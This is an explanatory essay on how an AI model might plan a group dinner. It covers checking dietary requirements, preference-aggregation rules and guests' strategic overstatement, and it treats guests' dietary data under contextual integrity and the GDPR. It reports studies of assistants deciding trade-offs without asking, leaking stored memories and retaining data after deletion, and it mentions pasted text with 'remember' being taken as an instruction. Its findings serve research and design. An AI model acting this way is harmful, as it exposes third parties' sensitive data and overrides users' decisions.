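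An assistant should therefore narrow the choice to one or two restaurants before calling, and put all its questions into one call outside busy hours. It should also say that it is an AI before anyone has to ask. Some restaurants will still hang up, and others may not answer. If the assistant still doesn't know whether a dish meets the rules, it can give the user a short list of questions to ask in person, or choose a restaurant that publishes its ingredients.

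The questions should be about ingredients and pans. "Is the risotto vegan?" invites a quick yes from someone who thinks that vegan means no meat. For the invented dinner, the assistant could ask:

"Does your vegetable stock contain any meat, fish or dairy? Can the kitchen make the risotto without wine, butter or cheese? Would they cook it in a clean pan that hasn't been used for pork?"

The assistant doesn't need to mention anyone's name or religion when it asks about the wine in the risotto. It should ask before the day of the dinner, because many kitchens part-cook risotto in the afternoon with the wine already in it, and by 8 o'clock it may be too late to leave the wine out.

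The booking may go through a staff member who doesn't know the answers, or through a program. Greene King, one of Britain's largest pub chains, has been testing a virtual assistant called Charlie that answers the phone at some of its pubs, according to City AM's *‘Slightly unnerving’: Greene King enlists AI to answer pub phones*. The user's assistant could arrange a wine-free risotto with a program like this without any cook hearing about it. The user's assistant should ask to speak to someone in the kitchen, or for written confirmation from the staff, and note who answered and when. If the reply is "it should be fine", it should keep the dish marked as unknown and ask what is in the stock.

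## Choosing for a group with different requirements

Once the assistant has checked menus, kitchens and times, it knows which restaurants each guest can eat at, but it still has to pick one for everybody. It can first drop every option that breaks anyone's hard constraint, then rank the rest by how much the guests would like them.

A person's safe set is the set of options that break none of their hard constraints. Suppose, in the invented dinner, that ten restaurants have a table for eight on Thursday. Guest C could eat a proper vegan meal at restaurants 1 to 6, Guest A could eat at 4 to 9, and only 5 and 6 have the rabbinic supervision that Guest B needs. The intersection of the three safe sets is restaurants 5 and 6, so the assistant compares only these two on price, noise and cuisine.

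If the assistant doesn't know whether a restaurant meets one guest's requirements, it leaves the restaurant out until the kitchen has answered, however much the other guests like it. It also checks requirements before preferences, because if it checked only the group's three favourites, it might never look at restaurants 5 and 6.

### Average, least misery and the Nash product

The second stage needs a rule for combining people's scores. Research on group recommender systems, which suggest a film, restaurant or trip to several people at once, offers many. Three are useful here:

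- Average: add up everyone's scores for an option and divide by the number of people.
- Least misery: give each option the lowest score that anyone gave it, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest.
- Nash product: multiply everyone's scores together. The rule comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, and one very low score pulls the whole product down.

In an invented case, four diners score a steakhouse and a vegetarian restaurant out of 10, and the fourth can't eat anything at the steakhouse.

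| Restaurant | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse | 9, 9, 9, 0 | 6.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetarian | 6, 6, 6, 8 | 6.5 | 6 | 1,728 |

The average again favours the restaurant where one diner would go hungry, and adding more people who love steak would widen the gap. The other two rules favour the vegetarian restaurant.

The Nash product gives the right answer only because the fourth diner scored the steakhouse 0. If the diner had given it 3, because they would enjoy the company and could eat a side salad, the product would have been 2,187 and the steakhouse would have won. Least misery would still choose the vegetarian restaurant, but it treats mild dislikes as prohibitions. Suppose two restaurants are safe for all four diners, and one scores 9, 9, 9 and 5 while the other scores 6 with everybody. Least misery picks the second, so three people lose 3 points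 each and the fourth gains 1. In *Finding Desirable Objects under Group Categorical Preferences* (2015), least misery was among the worst of nine common rules at reproducing a reference ranking, though that doesn't measure whether everybody could eat.

The two-stage method avoids both problems. The assistant rules out the steakhouse regardless of its scores, because it isn't in the fourth diner's safe set. The assistant can then use the average or the Nash product to choose among the remaining options.

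A rule called "average without misery" looks similar. In its usual form, it drops any option that someone scores below a threshold, then averages the group's scores for each remaining option. But the survey *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes it as leaving low ratings out of the average. A programmer who took that literally would delete the fourth diner's 0, and the steakhouse's average would rise to 9. Even the usual form doesn't distinguish dislike from prohibition. Someone who hates noise may score a bar 1 and a polite vegan may score a steakhouse 4, so the rule could drop the bar and keep the steakhouse.

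*A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) applies least misery to some members and the average to others. This protects particular people, but a dinner assistant needs to protect particular requirements, so that the group's choice has to accommodate Guest C's veganism but need not match her taste in music.

### Which rule a language model picks

If the developer doesn't specify a rule, the language model will in effect choose one. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total was different from the least-misery choice. In one case, one person rated option C 9 and the other rated it 1, while both rated option D 4, so C had the highest total and D was the least-misery choice. When the user let the model choose a reasonable method, GPT-5.6 Sol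 and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to trade off the preferences, the models made a recommendation without asking 93% to 98% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the option with the highest total rating 96% of the time with made-up ratings, but 56% of the time with real film ratings. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 44% and 27%. Running the same prompt twice produced different choices in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

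The models could apply both rules, and they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials when Du told them which one to use. When told that the user wanted to make the decision, they explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to choose. Only one of 3,600 answers picked an option anyway.

The test had only two people and no hard constraints, but it gives developers good reason to write the rule down. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever states their wishes most assertively. A model may also favour the most enthusiastic person. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) found that recommendations from Gemma 3, an open model, were most like those of a rule called "most pleasure", which chooses the option with the highest score from any one person. In the four-diner case, that rule would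 pick the steakhouse, by 9 to 8.

### Shared dishes and individual dishes

People who eat together don't all have to eat the same food. *FairFRESH* (Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini, 2026) describes a program that plans meals for households whose members follow different dietary rules. A model first predicts how much each person would like each food.

For shared meals, the program looks for a grain dish and a dal (a lentil or bean dish) that are in everyone's safe set and that the household has the ingredients to cook. It picks the pair that gives the worst-off person the highest score, which applies the least-misery rule only to safe options. Each person gets six dishes in all, and the program chooses the other four from that person's own safe set. It does this with a step-by-step version of the Nash product, giving the next dish to whoever would gain most in proportion to what they already have.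 If no shared pair is safe for everyone, the program plans only individual dishes.

Sathvik and colleagues tested this on simulated four-person households, 500 with Indian recipes and 500 with foods from an American diet survey. Sharing a grain and dal, instead of cooking them separately for each person, used 32% less of the pantry in the recipe test and 31% less in the survey test. Average predicted satisfaction fell by 4% and 3% respectively, because a shared dish has to suit everybody, but satisfaction was more equal. When the researchers dropped the condition that shared dishes be safe for all, 11.8% of people in the recipe test got a shared dish that broke one of their rules. Nobody did in the survey test, where the predicted scores already included a penalty for unsafe foods.

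Such a penalty can't replace a strict filter. Sathvik and colleagues prove that no finite penalty guarantees compliance close to a limit. If the limit is 500 mg of sodium, a soup with 501 mg gets almost no extra penalty, so a slightly better taste ranks it above a soup with 500 mg. With a rule such as "no pork", a dish either complies or doesn't, so a large enough penalty would rank every pork dish below every safe one. But the pork dishes would stay on the list, and the program could serve one once the safe dishes ran out. With a filter, it would serve nothing, which at least makes the problem obvious.

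The timing of the filter also matters. The main version of FairFRESH, which gives each person 20 individual foods, chooses the foods first, then removes unsafe ones without replacing them. With a simple scoring method that ignored health, people with diabetes or hypertension ended up with an average of 17.8 foods instead of 20 because some foods broke their dietary rules. The shared-meal version avoids this by choosing only from safe sets.

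The program has little information about ingredients. In the recipe test, a dish breaks a rule if its title or ingredient list matches an excluded category, and the only rules are vegetarian, no nuts and no dairy. A recipe that lists Worcestershire sauce would pass as vegetarian unless someone had entered the fact that the sauce usually contains anchovies. The survey foods have no ingredient lists, so the program uses common words in their descriptions to estimate what each dish uses from the pantry. The claim that every recommendation satisfied the "encoded" rules is therefore true but limited. The tests included no religious rules, and nobody ate the meals.

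A restaurant assistant can still use the same order of steps. In the hypothetical dinner, it could order shared starters that all seven guests can eat, then let each guest choose a main course from the dishes that are safe for them.

### When no option is safe for everyone

On Friday at 8, Guest B has no safe options, so the group has none either. An assistant that finds no option meeting everyone's requirements should first check that the conflict is real. It may have treated a preference, such as Thai food or a ten-minute walk, as a requirement, and relaxing it may bring back several restaurants. A phone call may also confirm that a restaurant meets a requirement the assistant couldn't verify.

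If there is still no restaurant that suits everyone, separate meals may solve the problem. Suppose the two kosher restaurants are full on Thursday. A kosher-supervised caterer can often deliver a sealed meal that another restaurant's kitchen heats in its wrapping. Guest B can then eat with the team, but from a foil tray while everyone else orders from the menu. He may be used to this or may hate it, so the assistant should ask him first. It should also ask the restaurant whether it allows outside food.

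Changing the venue or the time often works better. An office or a hired room can take food from several caterers, and moving from Friday to Thursday gives Guest B some safe options. The assistant then has to check again that the plan works for everyone.

If every option still leaves somebody out, the assistant should ask the user to decide. It could write, "I can't find anywhere on Friday that works for everyone. Thursday at 7 suits all the guests who have replied. Shall I move the dinner?" The user chose the day and may know whether it can change. If the assistant booked the option that excludes the fewest people without asking, the user wouldn't know there had been a decision to make.

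The assistant could instead drop whichever condition seems least important. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested this on 122 searches for a car. A simulated buyer fixes four things, including the make and the transmission, and has two or four further requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy. No car meets all of them. The assistant asks about each requirement, estimates from the conversation how much it matters to the buyer, drops the least important one and recommends a car.

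One method scores each requirement's importance from the buyer's answer about it, while another scores all the requirements at the end, using the whole conversation. With a small model that Kurmaz had trained for the task, the whole-conversation method dropped the right requirement 56% of the time, and the answer-by-answer method recommended the right car 48% of the time. These figures come from only about 25 searches. A method that looked for any workable change always found a car to recommend, but it dropped the right requirement 22% of the time at best.

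Ranking requirements by importance works less well for a group meal than for one person buying a car. The buyer can trade off their own requirements and reject a bad recommendation, but a guest can't as easily reject a restaurant that somebody else has already booked. More importantly, a ranking always puts some requirement last. If Guest A's halal diet, Guest B's kosher diet and Guest C's vegan diet conflict, even a perfect ranking would lead the assistant to break one guest's rule.

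A developer could solve this problem by adding every guest's hard constraints to the four things that the buyer has fixed, which the design never relaxes. The method could then drop soft preferences such as "Thai" or "close to the office", but never "kosher".

### One menu that everyone can eat

An assistant can prevent many conflicts by starting from a menu that everyone can eat and letting people ask for something else. Many guests will accept such a default, as they did at the conferences with vegetarian buffets. At six university events, organisers randomly gave people one of two reply forms, and those whose form made a plant-based meal the default were 43 percentage points more likely to choose it. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* reports that a default vegetarian menu at one large American university roughly quadrupled the odds of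 people choosing a vegetarian meal.

Simply promoting a dish seems to do much less. The review *How to Effectively Encourage Sustainable Food Choices* describes field experiments in which calling a plant-based dish the "dish of the day" made no significant difference. When three Cambridge college cafeterias increased the share of vegetarian options from 25% to 50%, sales of those options rose only 8%.

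Most of this research was meant to reduce the environmental harm of meat, and guests at the events could still choose it. It shows what people choose when getting meat takes an extra step, but not how they would react to a menu without meat. A vegetarian default also doesn't suit everyone with a dietary rule. It wouldn't help Guest B, and a vegan menu full of nuts and soya could be dangerous for a guest with allergies. The assistant therefore has to build the default from the safe sets of the actual guests.

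Some people will object that a minority's rule then binds everybody. In the four-diner case, three people each give up 3 points so that the fourth can eat. If the same four eat out every week, the other three may fairly complain that they never get steak.

One reply is that a default doesn't forbid anything. The Better Food Foundation, which promotes plant-based defaults, points out that organisers offer the plant-based meal first and let people opt for meat. This works when one kitchen can serve both. A steakhouse with a decent vegan main course, for example, would satisfy all four diners. But the reply fails if Guest B needs the whole kitchen to be kosher, or if another guest won't sit with people who are drinking, because those rules limit what everyone can have.

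Another reply is that the burdens are unequal, because three of the diners can eat vegetarian food without breaking any rule of their own, while the fourth can't eat at the steakhouse at all. This seems decisive for one dinner but less convincing for a weekly one, where the three diners' small sacrifices add up, although the burden on the fourth of being left out every week would grow faster.

The group can share the smaller sacrifices by taking turns choosing from the common safe set, perhaps an Indian restaurant one month and an Italian one the next. In *FairFRESH*, rotating the shared dishes over a week gave the worst-off person a 38% better score than the best pair of dishes the household could cook every day. Most of that gain came from not running out of ingredients, since with unlimited ingredients it was only about 3%. Rotation therefore does little to make any one meal fairer, but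 it keeps the group from choosing the same person's favourite every time. A turn at the steakhouse is fair only if the fourth diner can eat there or is away that evening.

### Why guests may overstate a requirement

The two-stage method gives guests a reason to exaggerate, because any hard constraint can remove a restaurant from the list. Someone who merely prefers Thai food could claim they can't eat Italian.

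*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this problem. In an assistance game with one user, that user has every reason to be honest. When the assistant serves several people, it maximises a combined score, such as the sum of their individual scores or the lowest one. Each person wants the best result for themselves and may get it by misleading the assistant.

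Suppose a Thai and an Italian restaurant are both safe for four diners. Guest D's honest scores are 8 for the Thai restaurant and 6 for the Italian one, while the other three diners each score them 5 and 7. The Italian restaurant ranks first under the average, least misery and the Nash product. If Guest D instead reports 10 and 0, the Thai restaurant ranks first under all three.

Some rules are also vulnerable to smaller exaggerations. When Sathvik and colleagues doubled one person's scores in a simulated household, 35% of the choices changed under a rule that maximised the total, and that person's true satisfaction rose by 16%. Under the rule that helps the worst-off person, halving someone's scores instead raised their satisfaction by 13%. Neither change helped under the Nash product, because multiplying all of one person's scores by the same number doesn't change which option has the highest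 product. But the Nash product is still vulnerable to a false 0 like Guest D's.

No formula removes the problem entirely. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care much more about what the assistant finally does than about the choices they make while it is learning from them. In that case, to give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, a method that doesn't involve chance must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes.

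For dinners, the assistant can use the two-outcome case by narrowing the list to two safe restaurants and holding a majority vote. Nobody then gains by voting against their real preference, but a guest could still exaggerate earlier to influence which two restaurants make the list.

Lying is also less attractive in another version of the game, where people first choose for themselves and the assistant then chooses for the group. Anyone who picks something they dislike to mislead the assistant has to live with it in the meantime. Fickinger and colleagues show that with three people, three options and a simple vote, this removes some opportunities for manipulation and adds none. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), describes a method of this kind in which honesty is always the best strategy, without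 putting one person in charge or limiting the outcomes to two.

Similarly, a guest at a real dinner who falsely claims to be vegan has to eat the vegan meal in front of colleagues, and probably at the next dinner too. Falsely claiming to be busy on Fridays is much easier. These models also assume that people know the rule and calculate how to exploit it, which few colleagues will do for the sake of one meal.

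The assistant shouldn't ask guests to prove that they have a requirement, because doubting a true claim usually does more harm than believing a false one. Guests who expect the organiser to ignore preferences have a good reason to present them as requirements. The assistant can make this less tempting by asking about preferences too and showing that it has considered them.

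## What the assistant may store and reveal

To choose a restaurant for the invented dinner, the assistant had to learn that Guest A eats only halal food, Guest B keeps kosher and Guest C is vegan. It still has to decide who else may learn these facts and how long to keep them.

### Guest C's diet in four settings

Guest C has told a colleague about her diet and would tell a waiter, but she might object if it turned up in a message to a client. Labelling the diet "private" or "public" therefore doesn't help much. Under contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information, so a fact that is fine to share in one setting can breach privacy in another.

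*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues) divides a transfer of information into five parts: the type of data, the subject (the person the data is about), the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or condition of the transfer. In the table, the type of data is always a vegan diet and the subject is Guest C.

| Sender | Recipient | Purpose | Does it fit what Guest C agreed to? |
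|---|---|---|---|
| Guest C | The user, through the assistant | Planning Friday's dinner | Yes, she chose to reply |
| The assistant | The restaurant | Getting her a meal | Probably, especially without her name |
| The assistant | The other guests | Explaining the choice of restaurant | No, the assistant told her the team wouldn't see her reply |
| The assistant | The user | Planning a dinner next year | Unclear |

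Next year's dinner differs from this year's only in its purpose. Many guests would be pleased that a colleague had remembered, but Guest C was asked, and answered, about only one Friday.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, turns part of this into a rule that a program can enforce. Each stored fact has a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the fact only if everyone who can see the current conversation is on that list. The list for Guest C's private reply includes only her and the user, so the assistant can use the reply when it writes to either of them. In a group chat that includes Guest D, the program leaves the fact out before it calls the language model, so the model can't leak it. If the program can't determine who is present, it supplies only public facts.

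In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu points out that this result follows from how the rule works, so it doesn't measure how well the system would resist real attacks.

The rule depends only on who is present, whatever the purpose. It would stop the assistant from telling the restaurant about Guest C's diet, even though she wants the restaurant to know, but it would let the user look it up indefinitely and for any reason. Because the user is also on every list, the assistant couldn't keep a promise to tell the user only which restaurants suit everyone and withhold the guests' other answers.

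### Sending the kitchen a meal order

An assistant can ask a kitchen for "one meal without pork or alcohol" without mentioning the guest's religion. Telling the cook that "one guest is Muslim" would disclose a belief and still leave the cook to guess whether the guest wants halal meat, avoids only pork, or has no restrictions at all.

The order has to fit what the guest can eat. Asking for a meal "without pork or alcohol" would be wrong for Guest A, who could then get chicken that isn't halal. If the restaurant has no halal meat, the assistant can order one meal without meat or alcohol. The staff might still guess the reason, but many people avoid both, and the order doesn't include the guest's name.

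Some requirements are harder to separate from a religion. Restaurant staff who receive an order for a sealed kosher meal can probably infer the religion of the guest who will eat it. The assistant can leave Guest B's name off the order, but everyone at the table will see who gets the meal.

The same approach works for dates. The assistant can tell the team that "Thursday suits the group better", which is enough for planning, rather than "Guest B can't do Fridays", which is likely to make people ask why. In a team of eight, though, colleagues may still work out whom the change is for.

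### What European law protects

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. IAPP's *CJEU limits transfer of sensitive personal data outside EU* lists the categories in the GDPR's predecessor, which include religious or philosophical beliefs, health and ethnic origin. The GDPR kept these and added others, such as genetic data. For a dinner, the most useful exception is explicit consent, which has to come from Guest A rather than the user.

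A note that Guest A is Muslim clearly falls under Article 9. A note that Guest A avoids pork and alcohol doesn't mention religion, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article broadly. In Case C-184/20 (2022), the Court considered a Lithuanian rule that required an authority to publish declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. It held that Article 9 covers a partner's name because the name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

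Two later rulings go further. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court said that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a stored guess about Guest A's religion isn't exempt just because it is wrong. In 2024 (C-21/23), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for somebody else. A team lunch order is similar evidence, since the person placing it may also be ordering for others.

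The CJEU also examined a draft agreement to send airline passenger records from the EU to Canada in its *Opinion of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 26 July 2017* (2017), known as Opinion 1/15. In its press release, the Court observed that these records may reveal passengers' dietary habits and that Canada could keep them for up to five years. It found the agreement incompatible with fundamental rights, partly because the agreement didn't rule out the transfer of sensitive data.

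The opinion is a good reason not to keep old meal orders for years, but it doesn't establish that every vegetarian lunch order is special-category data. The press release mentions dietary habits alongside sensitive information rather than as an example of it, and a government screening travellers poses a much greater threat than a colleague booking dinner.

Taken literally, C-184/20 could cover nearly everything in an inbox, since people can guess a religion from a surname. The Court hasn't said how likely such an inference must be. A cautious developer would treat "halal", "kosher" and "coeliac" as special-category data, and probably "vegan" too, because many vegans act on an ethical belief. In 2020 a British employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a protected philosophical belief, although it was applying equality law, not data protection law.

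### The household exemption and its limits

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do purely in their personal or household life, so someone who writes down friends' diets for a birthday dinner doesn't need their consent.

But the exemption is narrow. In 2003, in a case under the earlier law, the Court refused to apply it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish worker who had put details about her colleagues, including one's foot injury, on a public web page. The exemption also doesn't cover work. The dinner in our example is for a team at work, so the user may not be exempt, and the employer almost certainly isn't.

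The user's household exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant. The GDPR's preamble states that the law still applies to organisations that provide the means for household processing. If the company stores Guest C's diet on its servers, it has duties towards her, even though she has never opened an account. The number of duties depends partly on whether the company decides what to do with the data or only follows the user's instructions.

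In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including an exception for special-category data that ends up in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's answers. The exception would be of little use to an assistant that deliberately uses information about Guest A's diet.

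### Do models use memories in the right place?

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respect contextual integrity when they have a long memory. They invented ten users with about 147 stored facts each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. A model received all of one user's facts and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as asking a bank for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

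The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed inappropriately at least once across five attempts at every task. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

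With a single attempt per task, GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. The rate can't fall, because a fact that the model has revealed once keeps counting as a violation. Counting this way makes sense because a guest can't take back what a restaurant has been told. However, a rate of a quarter doesn't mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages.

Models often chose the right subject but shared the wrong details about it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but it also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. A dinner assistant would make the same mistake if it told the restaurant that Guest C is vegan and added that her doctor had suggested it.

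Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only the bare minimum, it revealed less of everything, including what the recipient needed. If the assistant leaves out Guest C's diet, she gets a meal she can't eat.

The models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 itself judged which facts were appropriate, and the researchers counted only clear-cut cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only when read together, and that a large part of the labels is missing from the published data. Still, the failure also appears in another test, *CI-Work*, where Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates of 16% to 51% when agents handled simulated office work.

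Training can greatly increase or reduce violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept a small Qwen model's violations on the *CIMemories* test below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model.

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, show that ordinary training can easily do the opposite. They built 3,000 examples of office help, such as scheduling meetings and finding documents, in two versions. One version taught a model to look through emails and files on its own initiative, and the other taught it to ask the user first. Neither contained a privacy violation. Models trained to use their own initiative became much worse at judging what to share in unrelated situations, while those trained to ask first barely changed. Relative to the original models, the first group's accuracy fell by an average of 70% on one test and by 15%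 on *CIMemories*.

This is awkward for a dinner assistant, because it finds Guest C's email by searching the user's records without being asked. A developer who trains an assistant to search more should test separately whether it also discloses more. Standard safety tests might not detect an increase in disclosure. When Goel and colleagues trained models on empathetic conversations and customer support, the models' privacy scores fell by about a fifth, while their scores for refusing harmful tasks barely changed.

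### Secrets that no single record contains

An assistant can also disclose something that nobody told it. Suppose a user mentions in three separate conversations that a colleague skipped lunch for a month, took a day off when the month ended, and is away from her desk every Friday at midday. The user never mentions her religion. If the user later asks the assistant to move the colleague's meeting with a client, it might tell the client that she will be at Friday prayers.

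*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemJoin, a test with 288 synthetic cases. In each case, a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several conversations. In one example, the user gives an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a public directory later shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. The assistant then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list.

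Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems, using the same small model to write the answers. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. The disclosure rate was 6% to 14% with the memory systems and 23% when the model saw every past conversation in full.

The lower rates don't prove that the memory systems protect people better. One system delivered all three details to the model only 60% of the time, so part of its low rate came from losing information. Some systems also caused disclosures that hadn't happened with the full history, including 15 of the 40 disclosures with a system called A-Mem.

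The researchers then tested safeguards on two of the systems. These are the results for A-Mem:

| Safeguard | Disclosures before | Disclosures after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 14% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Hiding personal details in the records | 14% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 14% | 6% | 20% | 19% |
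| Giving the model only one record | 14% | 0% | 20% | 13% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 14% | 0% | 20% | 28% |

Filtering appeared clearly best, but Yang and colleagues gave the filter information about what each task allowed, which a real assistant would have to work out. Most of the extra tasks completed with filtering also counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Completion was low throughout, and the study had no real users.

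Removing the links between records works well for a dinner. To write to the restaurant, a model needs a tally such as "one vegan meal, one without meat or alcohol", but not the guests' names, emails or calendars. The assistant can keep a separate list of who gets which meal until someone has to serve the plates.

### What commercial assistants keep and delete

OpenAI and Google have said that their assistants will be careful with sensitive facts. When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it was steering the model away from remembering details such as the user's health unless the user asked it to. Google said Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature would try to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it would discuss them on request. Both statements are about the user's own information, but in its example from the Italian launch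 of Alexa+, Amazon encourages the user to store the fact that Laura is vegetarian, and Laura has no part in the exchange.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested what assistants retain in practice. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and chatted as two invented people, each with 83 personal attributes. They chose unusual values for these attributes so that an assistant couldn't easily guess them. Then they deleted the chat history, kept the long-term memory and checked what remained.

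ChatGPT stored 81% of the attributes without being asked to remember them, including 91% of those about health. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 statement. Claude stored the least, at 31%.

Users couldn't see much of what the assistants had stored. Asking directly about each attribute revealed, on average, another 21% of the attributes beyond those shown on the page where users can view their memories. Gemini and Copilot showed users none of what they had stored.

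The share of attributes that Copilot stored also rose, from 40% to 65%, when the researchers pasted in a document or email containing words such as "remember". If Guest C had emailed the user "please remember I'm vegan", and the user had pasted that email into a chat for help with a reply, the assistant might have taken her words as an instruction to itself.

Deletion didn't always work. When the researchers asked again 48 hours after erasing everything, ChatGPT still answered 27% of the direct questions correctly and Copilot 24%, and diet was among the details Copilot revealed. The figures for Claude and Gemini were below 1%, though they were higher after training with pasted text.

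Jarin and colleagues also got Gemini to send emails. Details from memory that weren't in the current conversation appeared in 32% of their attempts. They tried to provoke these leaks, so everyday rates may be much lower.

The audit used two invented people and only free accounts, so it can't reliably rank the companies. It also tested only facts about the account holder. It is still unclear whether an assistant stores a guest's diet as readily or deletes it as incompletely, and the guest has no memory page to check.

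### Learning from earlier privacy decisions

Flemings and colleagues designed ARIEL, a system that decides some disclosure requests from the user's earlier answers so that the user isn't asked about every one. Suppose a user once let the assistant give a bank their full social security number to open an account. If the bank asks for part of the number for the same purpose, ARIEL approves the request, because the user has already agreed to share something more sensitive.

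It works in three steps:

1. A language model sorts each kind of data, recipient and purpose into levels, based on the user's past decisions and on general norms.
2. ARIEL finds earlier decisions that differ from the new request in at most one part.
3. Fixed rules compare the levels. An approval carries over to anything equally or less sensitive, and a refusal to anything equally or more sensitive. If earlier decisions conflict, the majority wins. If they don't settle the matter, ARIEL asks the user.

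The researchers tested ARIEL on surveys in which people had judged data sharing by voice assistants and by schools. They scored it with F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the requests a person would approve and rarely approves any others. With GPT-5, ARIEL scored 87 on the voice assistant survey and 85 on the school survey. GPT-5 alone, given the same past decisions and the option to say it was unsure, scored 80 and 74.

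Much of this advantage comes from leaving out hard cases. ARIEL referred 24% of the voice assistant requests and 47% of the school requests to the user, and its score excludes them. On the requests ARIEL decided, GPT-5 without it scored 86 and 82, only a few points lower. ARIEL is therefore useful mainly for recognising when to ask the user.

Applying it to guests would need a change, because in these surveys the data always belonged to the user or to a student. A user who tells everyone about their own gluten-free diet hasn't decided who may know about Guest C's. The assistant would have to reason from Guest C's own decisions, and it may have only one. If she agreed to let the restaurant know that she is vegan and why, the assistant can safely send the restaurant her diet without the reason. Her agreement doesn't cover telling the other guests, so the assistant should ask her before it tells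 them.

### What to write down, and for how long

In the invented dinner, a good entry might read as follows, with each part preventing a particular mistake: "Guest C: no animal products. Firm. She told the assistant herself, 3 June. For team meals. Check after one year."

The entry leaves out the reason for the diet because the booking doesn't depend on it. Recording a guessed reason is worse than recording a known one, since the guess may be a stereotype as well as special-category data. Omitting the reason is also more reliable than promising to delete it later, given how much ChatGPT and Copilot revealed after deletion. If the reason changes what the guest can eat, the assistant can record the practical difference, such as "needs a kitchen under rabbinic supervision".

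How far to trust the entry depends on its source. Guest C's own answer is better evidence than the user's recollection, and both are better than an inference from lunch orders. I would not keep inferences after the meal, because the assistant can make them again if it needs to, and a stored guess is easy to mistake for a fact a year later.

The date of an answer matters because people change. If one answer in ten went out of date each year (an invented figure), about 73% would still be right after three years. The assistant should recheck "eats anything" sooner than "vegan", because an outdated "eats anything" can leave a guest with nothing to eat, while an outdated "vegan" usually only means she gets a vegan meal she no longer needs.

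Expiry works only if the assistant doesn't restore the entry from the same source. If it deletes Guest C's diet but her email is still in the user's inbox, the next search will find the diet again. A note that she asked the assistant not to remember her diet would reveal that she has something to keep out of memory. A neutral instruction to ask her each time would prevent the search without revealing anything about what she eats.

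Guests also need a way to see and correct what the assistant has stored about them. The GDPR gives people these rights, but a company may struggle to find a record of Guest C's diet in a colleague's account, and she may not know it is there. The assistant can instead show her the entry in a private message when it next matters: "Last year you told me you eat no animal products. Is that still right? I can also delete it."

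That message partly resolves a conflict between privacy and convenience. If the assistant forgets everything after each meal, no colleague's account builds up a record of what the guests eat and when they worship. But forgetting also makes extra work for the guests with requirements, the people it protects. Guest C has to explain herself before every dinner and Guest B has to raise his Fridays again, while the guests who eat anything lose nothing.

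The guest should choose whether the assistant keeps a requirement on file, because the guest bears both the burden of repeating it and the risk of disclosure. When the assistant first asks about requirements, it can add, "Shall I remember this for future team meals, or delete it after Friday?" If the guest doesn't answer that question, deletion is the safer default for a religious rule, since asking again takes a minute and a disclosure can't be undone. For a severe allergy, the assistant should press for an answer before the dinner ends, and it should check again before the next meal even if it has stored the allergy.
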